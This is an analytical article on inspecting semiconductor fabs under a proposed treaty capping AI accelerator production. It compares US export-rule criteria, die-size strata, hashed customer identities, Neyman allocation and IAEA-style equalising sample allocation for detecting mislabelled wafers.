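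Inspectors would have been more likely to detect the real deception if they had tested what the design could do. Under a treaty that caps accelerator production, the dies would count towards the cap whether Sophgo or Huawei ordered them. The customer mattered in this case because US law restricts who may receive such chips. Treaty inspectors should therefore check whether the dies match the declared design and, separately, whether that design is an accelerator.

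The deception came to light because somebody compared a die from a finished product with TSMC's work. An inspectorate could prepare for such comparisons by keeping detailed images of every die it samples. If a suspicious accelerator turned up later, inspectors could search the images for the same die and find which product code and customer it was declared under. This might take a year or more, but it would work even if everyone had accepted the original label.

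### How the US rule classifies chips

The US government already requires chipmakers to sort orders in a way that relies less on the customer's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued what the industry calls the foundry (contract chipmaker) due diligence rule. In the rule, BIS (2025) writes that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips is "not hypothetical". The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

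Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and foundries had no guidance on those orders.

Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has an accepted status, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the foundry does the packaging, it must do so outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

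The limit is higher for packages without high-bandwidth memory. BIS's explanation of the rule gives 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. It gives no figure for 2028.

To apply these limits, an inspector who knows the node can work out a die's approximate transistor count by measuring its sides. The rule defines that count as the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre. At 200 million per square millimetre, a round figure for a leading node, 30 billion transistors correspond to a die of 150 square millimetres. At 100 million, they correspond to 300 square millimetres.

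| Criterion in the US rule | What it depends on | Can inspectors confirm it on a bare wafer? |
|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors | Manufacturing process | Yes, with a cross-section |
| Approximate transistor count of one die | Node and die area | Yes |
| Transistor count of the finished package | All the dies in the package | No, the packaging plant combines them later |
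| High-bandwidth memory | Contents of the package | No, though the die may have recognisable circuits for connecting to it |
| Designer status | Government vetting, headquarters and ownership | No |

BIS chose node and transistor count partly because companies can verify them. A foundry knows the node immediately and can learn the package's transistor count from the packaging company. Performance is harder to check. BIS notes that contracts may forbid foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge even from the file.

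Designers fall into three groups. The government vetted the approved designers, and the original rule listed 33 of them, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Authorised designers are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of partner countries, have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agree to provide information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. For any other designer, the foundry needs a qualifying transistor count or a licence.

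Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval, and could have remained authorised for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications.

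For much of this period it was unclear whether the rule still had force. The foundry rule created the presumption about what a chip was, but it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a letter reported in August 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that this made it uncertain whether foundries could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He asked the government to confirm that the requirement still applied, and wrote that foundries had generally complied anyway. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes the May announcement as covering the foundry rule, but the letter it quotes refers only to the AI Diffusion Rule.

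A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 settled much of this. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and gave the foundry checks a licence requirement of their own. A controlled advanced chip now needs a licence for any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Under the rule, transistor-count attestations no longer help designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and other restricted countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Designers based outside Taiwan and the partner countries cannot be authorised, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this includes Israeli ones. The application deadline remains 31 December 2026 unless the November rule changed it.

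TSMC then held several shipments while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this. A source told Nikkei that the rule also affects phone processors and car chips, because many products use nodes of 16 nm or below.

Treaty inspectors could borrow the US criteria for node and die area, but they should be wary of relying on whether a chip's designer is approved. The US rule is meant to stop customers from deceiving foundries, so it can rely on what a foundry reports about the customer and the package. Treaty inspectors have to consider that the foundry itself may be lying. If they sampled the output of approved designers lightly, a foundry could hide accelerators by recording them as one of those designers' phone chips.

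A broad classification also does less harm in a treaty inspection than under the US rule. Paperwork or licensing may delay a phone chip that falls into the rule's controlled category, but if a sampling plan puts the same chip in a stratum with accelerators, the only consequence is that inspectors might examine one of its wafers.

### Using the product label as a reference

The product label is most useful after inspectors have selected a wafer, because it identifies the design to compare the wafer with. They could start by counting the dies and measuring one. If the count and size match, they could compare the visible layout with an image of the genuine product. For some wafers, they could also strip a die layer by layer and compare a randomly chosen patch with the layout file used to make the masks. Stripping a die takes much longer than counting dies, but it can expose an accelerator designed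 to look like another large chip.

The comparison is only as reliable as the reference layout. If the operator supplies the layout file, it can submit an accelerator design under the phone processor's name, and every selected wafer will match. A file from the chip's designer is better evidence, if the designer isn't part of the deception.

For a consumer chip such as a phone processor, inspectors can avoid both problems by buying the phone in a shop and removing the chip. If the operator claims to be making that chip, the dies on the wafer should look like it. But many data-centre and networking chips never go on general sale, and a new product may spend months in the fab before its launch. For these, inspectors would have to rely on the designer's file at first and check it against a finished chip later.

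Inspectors also need to stop anyone from changing a reference after they have selected a wafer. When a new mask set arrives, the operator could give them a cryptographic hash of the layout file, a short string that changes if the file does. Inspectors would see the design only if they later selected a wafer of that product. They would then receive the file and check that it produced the same hash. Each mask revision would need a new hash.

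An expert also has to decide whether each design counts as an accelerator, a check that might have caught the Sophgo dies. Each design needs this review only once, however many wafers follow. The expert needs a definition of an AI chip, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not yet provide.

The number of references could be a burden. Suppose the example fab makes 400 products (an invented figure) with 200 wafers each. A simple random sample of 800 wafers would include at least one wafer from about 346 of them, so inspectors would need references for most of the catalogue every quarter. They could reuse most of these in later quarters, but the first year would be a lot of work. They could limit the layout comparison to products whose dies are large enough to raise the question.

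For some sales of AI chips to China, a US export rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check the chip's performance against its stated specifications. The laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and it chooses the sample itself. A treaty inspectorate should insist on the same right, because an operator that chose the wafers could leave out the mislabelled ones.

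### Die size as a stratum

The declaration lists die size in the product's description, but inspectors can also measure it, which makes it a much better basis for strata than the product code. Inspectors could divide each node family into two or three bands of die area. Each wafer would fall into one band, except wafers shared by several customers, which need a separate rule.

The bands are useful because different dies need different tests. By a standard approximation, a wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, but only about 60 of the largest accelerator dies. Even a very simple test should therefore identify large accelerator dies in a small-die stratum with a probability close to 100%.

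In a stratum of large dies, inspectors need the slower electrical tests or teardowns. If a die count takes ten minutes and a teardown takes twenty hours (both invented figures), inspectors could count the dies on 120 wafers in the time one teardown takes. Separating the two kinds of wafer lets them plan for this difference and avoid wasting teardowns on wafers they can clear with a microscope.

An operator can respond by building its accelerators from small dies. BIS describes a case in which a customer orders dies just below the transistor limit and has another company combine them in a package that exceeds the performance limit. The individual dies would then fall in the same size band as phone processors, so counting them would not reveal the accelerators. Such dies need circuits along their edges to communicate at high speed, and inspectors could look for those. But many ordinary processors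 also combine several dies, so finding the circuits would only be a reason to look more closely.

Inspectors should therefore compare layouts on at least some wafers in every die-size stratum. If they only counted dies in the small-die stratum, an operator could split its accelerators into small dies with almost no risk of detection.

### What customer history can show

Customer names make poor strata, but they can point inspectors to orders that deserve extra attention. BIS requires foundries to fill in a vetting form for authorised designers. Its questions cover whether the firm is legitimate, whether it appears on a US screening list, whether anyone seems to be paying too much, and whether a freight-forwarding company is listed as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any unresolved concern before it proceeds.

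A treaty inspectorate could also ask whether a new firm has placed an unusually large order, whether a customer's owners have recently changed, or whether the chips ever appear in products that people can buy. The last question suits cases like Sophgo's. A customer that orders 3 million large dies should be able to show where they went, which may be difficult if it was acting for someone else.

These checks should add to the random sample rather than replace part of it, because an operator that knows which customers look suspicious will hide its wafers under the name of a customer that doesn't.

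### Sampling with coded customer names

A fab's customers would object to an inspectorate seeing their names next to their orders. The number of wafers a company orders on a new node can reveal an unannounced product or its sales forecast. Foundries already report authorised designers' names, product names and quantities to BIS, but BIS is a US agency, while an international inspectorate would employ people from rival countries.

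The simplest way to protect customers' identities is to replace each name with a code. Inspectors could still sample wafers from every code, but they could not check the declaration against a customer's records, look into the customer's history, or buy its products to use as references. They also could not tell whether the operator had split one customer across several codes or combined several customers under one.

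Replacing customer names with codes may not hide who the customers are. Anyone who follows the industry can probably guess the largest buyer on the newest node. If the same code covers all of a customer's lots, learning the name behind one lot also reveals how many wafers that customer ordered in total. Issuing new codes every quarter limits what is revealed to that quarter's orders, but it prevents inspectors from following a customer from one quarter to the next.

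It would be better for the operator to give inspectors a hash of the customer's name for each lot before they draw the sample. The operator would have to add a different random number to the name for each lot before hashing it. Otherwise an inspector could instantly hash the names of all 534 TSMC customers and look for matches. With the random numbers, two lots from the same customer have unrelated hashes. If inspectors later need the name for one lot, the operator reveals the name and the random number, and inspectors check that they produce the original hash, which prevents the operator from switching to a more convenient name after the draw.

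Inspectors would still have to limit how many names they ask for. Suppose they take one wafer from each of 800 of the example fab's 3,200 lots and ask for all 800 names. They could then estimate the share of a customer with 20% of the lots to within about 1.2 percentage points (one standard error), which is good market intelligence. If they asked for only 40 names, chosen at random, the error would be about 6.3 points. They could ask for more names only when a wafer failed a test.

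If each lot has a separate hash, inspectors can no longer stratify by customer, because they cannot tell which lots share a customer. This is a small loss, since an operator can easily falsify the customer name. Inspectors can still stratify by node family and die size.

Reference designs are harder to keep secret, because inspectors have to compare them with real dies. Designers could deposit their layout files with a laboratory that they and the inspectorate both accept. The laboratory would compare the files with the wafer and report only whether they matched and whether the design met the treaty's definition of an accelerator. The treaty would have to override any contract that prevents this comparison. Inspectors would also need to be able to test the laboratory, for example by occasionally sending it a die they know does not match.

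## What does Neyman allocation optimise, and does that suit a search for hidden wafers?

Once inspectors have chosen their strata, they have to decide how many wafers to take from each. The simplest method is proportional allocation, which uses the same sampling fraction everywhere, so a stratum with a quarter of the wafers gets a quarter of the sample. The best-known alternative in survey statistics is Neyman allocation, which takes more from strata that are larger or more varied. It produces the most precise estimate of a total for a given budget. Inspectors have some use for such estimates, but Neyman allocation is poorly suited to searching for hidden wafers, which is a different task.

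### Where the rule came from

Neyman set out his allocation rule in about two pages of *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), a paper mostly about whether statisticians should draw samples at random or pick districts that resemble the country as a whole. The British statistician Arthur Bowley had recommended sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Neyman showed that dividing the sample differently gives a more precise estimate if some strata vary more than others and the statistician can estimate by how much.

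Neyman had in mind a real survey of Poland's working class, who were numerous in some districts and almost absent in others. He thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from a stratum where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. But he advised against dropping the 5% stratum, because it might contain just as many workers in total, and their families might live quite differently.

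The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the same result in 1923. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, his paper became known only after Neyman's appeared. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) find it curious that Neyman did not cite Tschuprow, and suggest that the kind interpretation is an oversight. They think Neyman had more influence because Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far removed from practical surveys.

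### Deriving the rule

The rule uses four quantities for each stratum, which the letter h identifies.

| Symbol | Meaning in a fab |
|---|---|
| Nₕ | Number of wafers in the stratum |
| nₕ | Number of those wafers that inspectors examine |
| Sₕ | Spread: the standard deviation of the measured value among the stratum's wafers |
| cₕ | Cost of testing one wafer from the stratum |

To estimate a total, inspectors average their measurements in each stratum, multiply each average by Nₕ, and add up the results. A different random draw would give a slightly different answer. The variance measures how widely these possible answers scatter around the true total:

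V = Σ Nₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ − Σ NₕSₕ²

The sign Σ means "add up over all strata". The second sum does not contain nₕ, so inspectors can't change it by dividing the sample differently. They therefore minimise the first sum while keeping the total cost of the tests, Σ cₕnₕ, within the budget. The university lecture *Optimum Allocation* (2024) also includes a fixed cost for the survey, which reduces the money available for tests but doesn't affect how to divide it.

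Adding one wafer to a stratum's sample reduces the first sum by about Nₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ². The reduction per unit of money is therefore Nₕ²Sₕ² / (cₕnₕ²). If this is higher in one stratum than in another, inspectors can get a better estimate for the same budget by moving money to the first. They have found the best division when the figure is the same everywhere. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for nₕ gives the rule:

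nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ / √cₕ

A stratum with twice as many wafers, or twice the spread, gets twice the sample. A stratum where each test takes four times as much labour gets half the sample. By the earlier figures, a teardown takes 120 times as much labour as a die count, so inspectors would test about 11 times as many wafers in a stratum that needs only die counts as in an otherwise identical one that needs teardowns.

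Neyman's original version has no costs. He fixed the total number of units, n, and split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided. That term reaches its minimum, zero, when nₕ is proportional to NₕSₕ, which gives

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NₕSₕ

The version with costs is now standard. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a survey software manual, notes that the same division also gives the lowest cost for a given variance. If every stratum has the same spread and cost, both versions reduce to proportional allocation.

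### Estimating totals in a fab

Neyman allocation is a good choice when inspectors want the total of something they can measure on every wafer, such as die area or transistor count. They might need such a total to check an operator's declared figure, or to apply a production cap written in transistors instead of chips.

Suppose a fab makes 30,000 wafers of 3 nm products and 24,000 wafers on nodes of 16 nm and older. Transistors per wafer have a standard deviation of 2 trillion in the first group and 0.5 trillion in the second (invented figures). Then NₕSₕ is 60,000 for the first group and 12,000 for the second, so inspectors should take five 3 nm wafers for every older one, even though the first group is only a quarter larger. The older wafers carry so few transistors that errors in estimating their average hardly affect the total.

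The rule requires an estimate of the spread. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) lists this as one of two assumptions behind Neyman's formula, the other being an equal cost per unit. For a measured quantity, inspectors can easily estimate the spread from last quarter's measurements. In the first quarter, they could use a small preliminary sample, as Neyman suggested.

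Inspectors can gain even more by choosing strata that suit the quantity being estimated. Bombelli and Sacco (2025), in *A way to manage a stratification on continuous variables*, planned a survey of turnover among about a million Italian enterprises. With 210 strata defined in advance, the optimal allocation used 15,001 enterprises. When an algorithm chose 64 strata by turnover and number of employees, they calculated that 5,555 enterprises would give the same precision. Die-size bands should help similarly when inspectors estimate total die area, because the wafers within a band are more alike.

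### Minimum samples and mixed allocations

The Neyman formula can give a sample size larger than the number of wafers in a small, varied stratum. It can also give a sample size of one for a stratum where inspectors need several wafers to estimate the spread. Survey planners therefore set a minimum and a maximum sample size for each stratum.

*Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2023) proves that the best allocation within such limits gives some strata their minimum, gives others their maximum, and divides what is left among the rest in proportion to NₕSₕ. To sort the strata into these groups, the algorithm first applies Neyman allocation with only the maximums. It then raises any stratum below its minimum to that minimum, subtracts those units from the budget, and starts again with the remaining strata.

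Planners can also guard against a poor estimate of the spread by mixing Neyman and proportional allocation. This adds little variance to Neyman allocation, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018), in *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, tested the idea on 102,172 French industrial firms in 88 strata, with a sample of 1,000. The standard deviation of the estimated total turnover was €24.7 billion with proportional allocation and €9.8 billion with Neyman allocation. Averaging the two allocations gave €11.4 billion, about nine-tenths of the possible improvement.

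The mix also estimated the number of firms in the Paris region, which the sample was not designed to measure, much more precisely than pure Neyman allocation did. The standard deviation of that estimate was 67% higher with Neyman allocation than with proportional allocation, but only 15% higher with the mix. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa's own method put 64% of the weight on proportional allocation. The resulting mix was slightly less precise on turnover and slightly more precise on location.

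### When the answer is yes or no

To apply the rule to a search, inspectors would give each wafer the value 1 if it is mislabelled and 0 if it is not. The total is then the number of mislabelled wafers. If a share p of a stratum is mislabelled, its average value is p. The mislabelled wafers lie 1 − p above that average and the others lie p below it. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), so the spread is

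Sₕ = √(p(1 − p))

If the operator is honest, p is zero in every stratum, and so is the spread. The formula then divides zero by zero and gives no allocation. Estimating the spread from past inspections doesn't help. If every wafer sampled in a quarter passes, the estimated spread is zero everywhere. If a single 5 nm wafer fails, the estimate is positive only in the 5 nm stratum, and the formula assigns the entire next sample to that stratum.

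Inspectors therefore have to guess how much cheating each stratum contains. Even if they have some basis for these guesses, the guesses affect the allocation only weakly. When p is small, the spread is close to √p, so a stratum that inspectors consider 100 times as likely to contain mislabelled wafers gets only about 10 times the sampling fraction.

Neyman allocation is correct for estimating a total, but inspectors searching for a violation need only one mislabelled wafer to prove it. If they knew that every wafer in a stratum was mislabelled, that stratum would be the best place to search. Neyman allocation would take no wafers from it, because its spread would be zero and there would be nothing left to estimate.

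Neyman allocation becomes more useful after inspectors have found a mislabelled wafer, because they then need to estimate how many others there are. Follow-up samples would also give them real rates to put into the formula.

### Five strata and 303 wafers

The example fab shows how much the guesses matter. Its 80,000 wafers a quarter now fall into five strata, with 41,000 wafers at 3 nm instead of the 20,000 assumed for the exposure count. A mislabelled wafer in the stratum of declared accelerators would carry an undeclared accelerator recorded as a declared one. Inspectors can examine 303 wafers, a number that depends on how sure they want to be of detecting a violation. Each test costs the same and never misses a mislabelled wafer. The wafer counts and guessed rates are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

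| Stratum | Wafers (Nₕ) | Guessed share mislabelled | Spread (Sₕ) | NₕSₕ | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared 3 nm accelerators | 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.0499 | 499 | 38 | 32 |
| Other 3 nm products | 30,000 | 1% | 0.0995 | 2,985 | 114 | 194 |
| 3 nm engineering lots | 1,000 | 4% | 0.1960 | 196 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 nm products | 15,000 | 0.25% | 0.0499 | 749 | 57 | 49 |
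| 16 nm and older | 24,000 | 0.01% | 0.0100 | 240 | 90 | 15 |
| Total | 80,000 | | | 4,669 | 303 | 303 |

For proportional allocation, inspectors multiply each wafer count by 303/80,000, which gives 37.9, 113.6, 3.8, 56.8 and 90.9. For Neyman allocation, they multiply each NₕSₕ by 303/4,669, which gives 32.4, 193.7, 12.7, 48.6 and 15.6. Rounded to the nearest wafer, both sets add up to 304, so the oldest stratum has one wafer fewer in the table under both allocations.

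Rounding like this is common but not always optimal. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) describes an exact method by Wright, equivalent to the one used to assign seats in the US Congress to states. In both allocations, Wright's method would remove the extra wafer from the other 3 nm products instead, but the variance would differ by less than 0.01%.

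Neyman allocation moves most of the sample from the oldest nodes to the other 3 nm products. If inspectors required at least 20 wafers from every stratum, the engineering lots and the oldest nodes would get 20 each. The other three strata would share the remaining 263 in proportion to NₕSₕ and get 31, 185 and 47.

The guesses imply about 405 mislabelled wafers in the quarter. If inspectors halved every guess, the allocation would stay the same to the nearest wafer, because only the ratios between strata matter. They can therefore allocate the sample without knowing how much the operator is cheating overall, as long as they know how the cheating is spread across the strata.

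The next table shows the effect of getting this wrong on the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated and true number of mislabelled wafers. Errors are rounded to the nearest ten. The last column still has 405 mislabelled wafers, but they make up the same share of every stratum. The half-and-half mix samples 35, 154, 9, 53 and 52 wafers from the five strata.

| Allocation | Standard error if the guesses are right | Standard error if the rate is the same everywhere |
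|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 320 | 330 |
| Half-and-half mix | 280 | 350 |
| Neyman | 270 | 510 |

Neyman allocation is slightly better than proportional allocation if the guesses are right and much worse if they are wrong. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment could give worse results than sampling in proportion to size. The mix would be a sensible compromise for inspectors who wanted this estimate. But even in the best case, the standard error is two-thirds of the number they want to estimate, so a sample of 303 wafers is far too small for a useful count.

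Even if the guesses are right, Neyman allocation is not the best way to find a mislabelled wafer. Inspectors would be most likely to find one by taking all 303 sample wafers from the engineering lots, where 1 in 25 is mislabelled. Neyman allocation takes only 13 from there. But examining only engineering lots would be a bad plan in practice, because an operator who learned of it would hide its accelerators somewhere else.

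An operator can respond to Neyman allocation in the same way. With the allocation above, inspectors examine 1 in 155 of the other 3 nm wafers and 1 in 1,600 of those on the oldest nodes. An operator who knows these rates has a good reason to record its accelerators as 28 nm chips, unless exposure counts would reveal the false record. If it did so, the guess of 0.01% that justified the light sampling would be wrong.

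## How should samples be divided when the operator chooses where to hide?

An operator that plans to hide accelerators will look for the stratum with the least risk for what it gains, which may not be the most lightly sampled one. If a wafer of accelerators made on an old node is worth a tenth as much to the operator as one made at 3 nm, the operator has to hide ten times as many wafers for the same gain, which gives inspectors more chances to find one.

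We can compare hiding places using two quantities. The value weight, v, is how much accelerator capability one mislabelled wafer in a stratum gives the operator, relative to a reference wafer. The goal quantity, M, is the smallest amount of undeclared production the inspection is designed to detect, counted in reference wafers. For the example fab, the reference is a 3 nm wafer of accelerators and M is 400, or about 24,000 large dies before losses. The weights are 1 for the three 3 nm strata, 0.6 for 5 nm and 0.1 for 16 nm and older. These figures are assumptions, and the detection probabilities below are calculated from them unless a source is named.

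### The chance of missing every mislabelled wafer

Suppose a stratum has N wafers, r of them mislabelled, and inspectors examine n wafers chosen at random. The first wafer they draw is genuine with probability (N − r)/N. If it is, the second is genuine with probability (N − r − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of missing all r mislabelled wafers is the product of n such terms:

P(miss) = (N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − r − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

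This is the hypergeometric formula. A simpler approximation starts from the mislabelled wafers. Each has a probability of n/N of being in the sample. If these chances were independent, all r wafers would escape with probability

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^r

The mislabelled wafers' chances of escaping selection are not quite independent. If one is left out of the sample, the n selected wafers must all come from the rest, so each of the others is slightly more likely to be selected. The true chance of missing them all is therefore never higher than the approximation, which assumes independence. With 30,000 wafers, 400 of them mislabelled and 173 examined, the exact chance is 9.7% and the approximation is 9.9%.

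Inspectors draw a separate random sample from each stratum, so the chance that they miss everything the operator has hidden is the product of the chances for each stratum. An operator with an 80% chance of escaping detection in one stratum and a 50% chance in another has a 40% chance of escaping detection in both.

The operator can use the same formula to choose a hiding place. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each mislabelled wafer adds about n/N to the operator's risk. (A total of 2.3 corresponds to a 10% chance of escaping.) The wafer also brings the operator v closer to its goal. The risk per reference wafer gained is therefore

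(n/N) / v

As long as the approximation holds, the operator does best by hiding everything in the stratum where this ratio is lowest. Under the Neyman allocation, the ratio is 0.63% on the oldest nodes and 0.32% among the declared accelerators, so the operator would hide its 400 wafers in the latter and have a 27% chance of escaping detection.

### The equalising allocation

Inspectors can improve the allocation by moving part of the sample from strata with a high ratio to the stratum with the lowest. No further improvement is possible once the ratio is the same in every stratum. This is the equalising allocation, under which the probability of detection is the same wherever the operator hides the goal quantity.

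To find the sample sizes, let β be the chance of a miss that inspectors are willing to accept. An operator that uses only one stratum needs M/v mislabelled wafers there. Setting its chance of escaping equal to β gives (1 − n/N)^(M/v) = β, and therefore

n = N(1 − β^(v/M))

Inspectors round the answer up to the next whole wafer.

Nuclear inspectors have used this formula for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons. IAEA (1982), a volume of its safeguards manual, derives the formula with M as an amount of uranium or plutonium and v as the average amount per item. In one example, a fuel plant has one stratum of 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each and another of 47,760 items with 5 kg each. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, inspectors need to check 470 items from the first stratum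 and 475 from the second. The samples are almost the same size because the second stratum has about four times as many items, but each holds a quarter as much uranium.

The formula sizes each stratum's sample as if the operator would hide everything there, but it also covers an operator that spreads its wafers across several strata. If the operator gets an amount m of its total M from one stratum, its chance of escaping detection there is β^(m/M). Multiplying these chances across the strata adds the exponents, which sum to 1 because the amounts sum to M, so the overall chance of escaping is still β. The IAEA manual checks this with three ways of splitting 1,500 kg among seven strata. The chances of a miss are 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%, just below the intended 5% because the sample sizes are rounded up.

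This result is accurate only if inspectors recognise every mislabelled wafer they select and mislabelled wafers are a small share of their stratum. The chance of a miss can exceed β if inspectors fail to recognise a mislabelled wafer they have selected. If mislabelled wafers are a large share of the stratum, the approximation overstates the chance of a miss, so β is still an upper limit.

### Three ways to divide 303 wafers

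With β at 10%, the formula gives the following samples for the example fab.

| Stratum | Wafers | Value weight | Mislabelled wafers needed to reach M | Sample | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared 3 nm accelerators | 10,000 | 1 | 400 | 58 | 1 in 172 |
| Other 3 nm products | 30,000 | 1 | 400 | 173 | 1 in 173 |
| 3 nm engineering lots | 1,000 | 1 | 400 | 6 | 1 in 167 |
| 5 nm products | 15,000 | 0.6 | 667 | 52 | 1 in 288 |
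| 16 nm and older | 24,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 14 | 1 in 1,714 |
| Total | 80,000 | | | 303 | |

This calculation gave the 303 wafers in the Neyman example. The total is roughly the value-weighted output (the sum of each stratum's wafers times its weight) multiplied by ln(1/β) and divided by the goal quantity M. Here the value-weighted output is 52,400 reference wafers, which gives 302. Raising the detection probability to 95% would require about 390 wafers, and halving the goal quantity would require about 600.

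The next table compares the three allocations of 303 wafers. The figures come from the exact formula.

| Where the operator hides the goal quantity | Equalising | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared 3 nm accelerators | 90.7% | 78.9% | 73.0% |
| Other 3 nm products | 90.3% | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| 3 nm engineering lots | 95.4% | 87.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 nm products | 90.6% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
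| 16 nm and older | 92.2% | over 99.9% | 93.5% |
| The operator's best choice, including any mix | 90.2% | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Neyman allocation, for which the approximate formula gives 72%, fails because it relied on a guess that there was little cheating among the declared accelerators. Proportional allocation spends 90 wafers on the oldest nodes, where an operator would need thousands of mislabelled wafers and could hardly escape detection anyway. Inspectors who sampled the same fraction of every stratum would need about 460 wafers, about 50% more, to guarantee a 90% chance of detection.

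The detection probability for the engineering lots exceeds 90% because the operator would have to mislabel 400 of only 1,000 wafers. Five samples would be enough, giving 92.3%. The IAEA manual gives a closer approximation for such cases. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr compared the agency's usual formula with the exact one and found that the exact calculation needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards.

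For the example fab, the exact formula requires one fewer wafer from each stratum, for a total sample of 298. But these smaller samples guarantee a 90% detection probability only against an operator that uses a single stratum. An operator can also reach the goal quantity by putting about 41 mislabelled wafers among the declared accelerators, 126 in the engineering lots, 165 at 5 nm and 1,343 on the oldest nodes, which lowers the detection probability to 89.2%. The simple formula's slightly larger samples protect inspectors against such mixtures. Smaller samples don't always lose this protection. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) derives smaller samples for one class of nuclear measurements while keeping detection dependent only on the total amount falsified.

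The low sampling fraction for the oldest nodes depends on their weight of 0.1, which assumes that a wafer declared at 28 nm really was made at 28 nm. If an operator could record 3 nm accelerators as 28 nm chips without being caught by the exposure counts on the EUV scanners, 400 wafers would be enough, and 14 samples would have only a 21% chance of detecting them. Inspectors would then have to give that stratum a weight of 1 and examine 138 of its wafers. The plan therefore relies partly on the exposure counts to keep the number of samples low.

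Spreading each stratum's sample across lots still helps. If the 400 mislabelled wafers among the other 3 nm products fill 16 whole lots, taking one wafer from each of 173 lots raises the detection probability from 90% to about 92%.

### Why no other division guarantees more

The IAEA manual also treats the problem as a game. The operator places falsified items to make a miss as likely as possible, and inspectors choose sample sizes to minimize that worst-case chance. For the fuel plant, solving the game gives 479 and 477 samples in the two large strata, compared with 470 and 475 from the simpler formula. The solution also includes the operator's best strategy, which can be used to prove that the inspectors cannot do better, though the manual describes it as of no interest to the inspector.

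In the game's solution, the operator mislabels the same share of every stratum. For the example fab this share is 400/52,400, or 0.76%, which means about 76 declared accelerator wafers, 229 other 3 nm wafers, 8 in the engineering lots, 115 at 5 nm and 183 on the oldest nodes. Every wafer that inspectors pick then has the same 0.76% chance of being mislabelled, so a sample of 303 wafers has just over a 90% chance of detecting the mislabelling, almost regardless of how inspectors divide it among the strata. No allocation can therefore guarantee much more than 90%, and the equalising allocation does guarantee 90%.

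The formula does not include the cost of a test. The manual extends the game to strata with different inspection costs and gets the same sample sizes once M and β are fixed. Neyman allocation, by contrast, takes fewer wafers where tests are expensive. Suppose each declared accelerator takes twenty hours to tear down. Examining 29 of them instead of 58 would save 580 hours, but the detection probability in that stratum would fall to 69%, and the operator would hide there instead. If inspectors don't have the resources for the full plan, they should accept a higher β or a larger M for the whole fab rather than take fewer samples from only the expensive strata.

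Inspectors can also publish an equalising allocation. An operator that knows the sample sizes gains nothing from them, because no stratum is a better hiding place than the others. Only the random draw has to stay secret until the declaration is final. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of game theory applied to inspections, shows that an inspector can act as a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Publishing the allocation also helps in a treaty, because the parties have to agree on the inspection effort beforehand and a secret allocation would be hard to negotiate.

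Game theorists distinguish yes-or-no checks from measurements. In *Attributes Sampling*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) deal with yes-or-no checks, where any difference between the declaration and the item is obvious once someone looks. Such checks never cause a false alarm about an honest operator. Counting dies on a wafer is close to this kind of check. *Stratified Variables Sampling*, a later chapter of the same book, covers inspectors comparing measured quantities with declared ones, where measurement error can cause a false alarm. Its main theorem, which covers measurements in several strata, is the counterpart of the theorem for yes-or-no checks.

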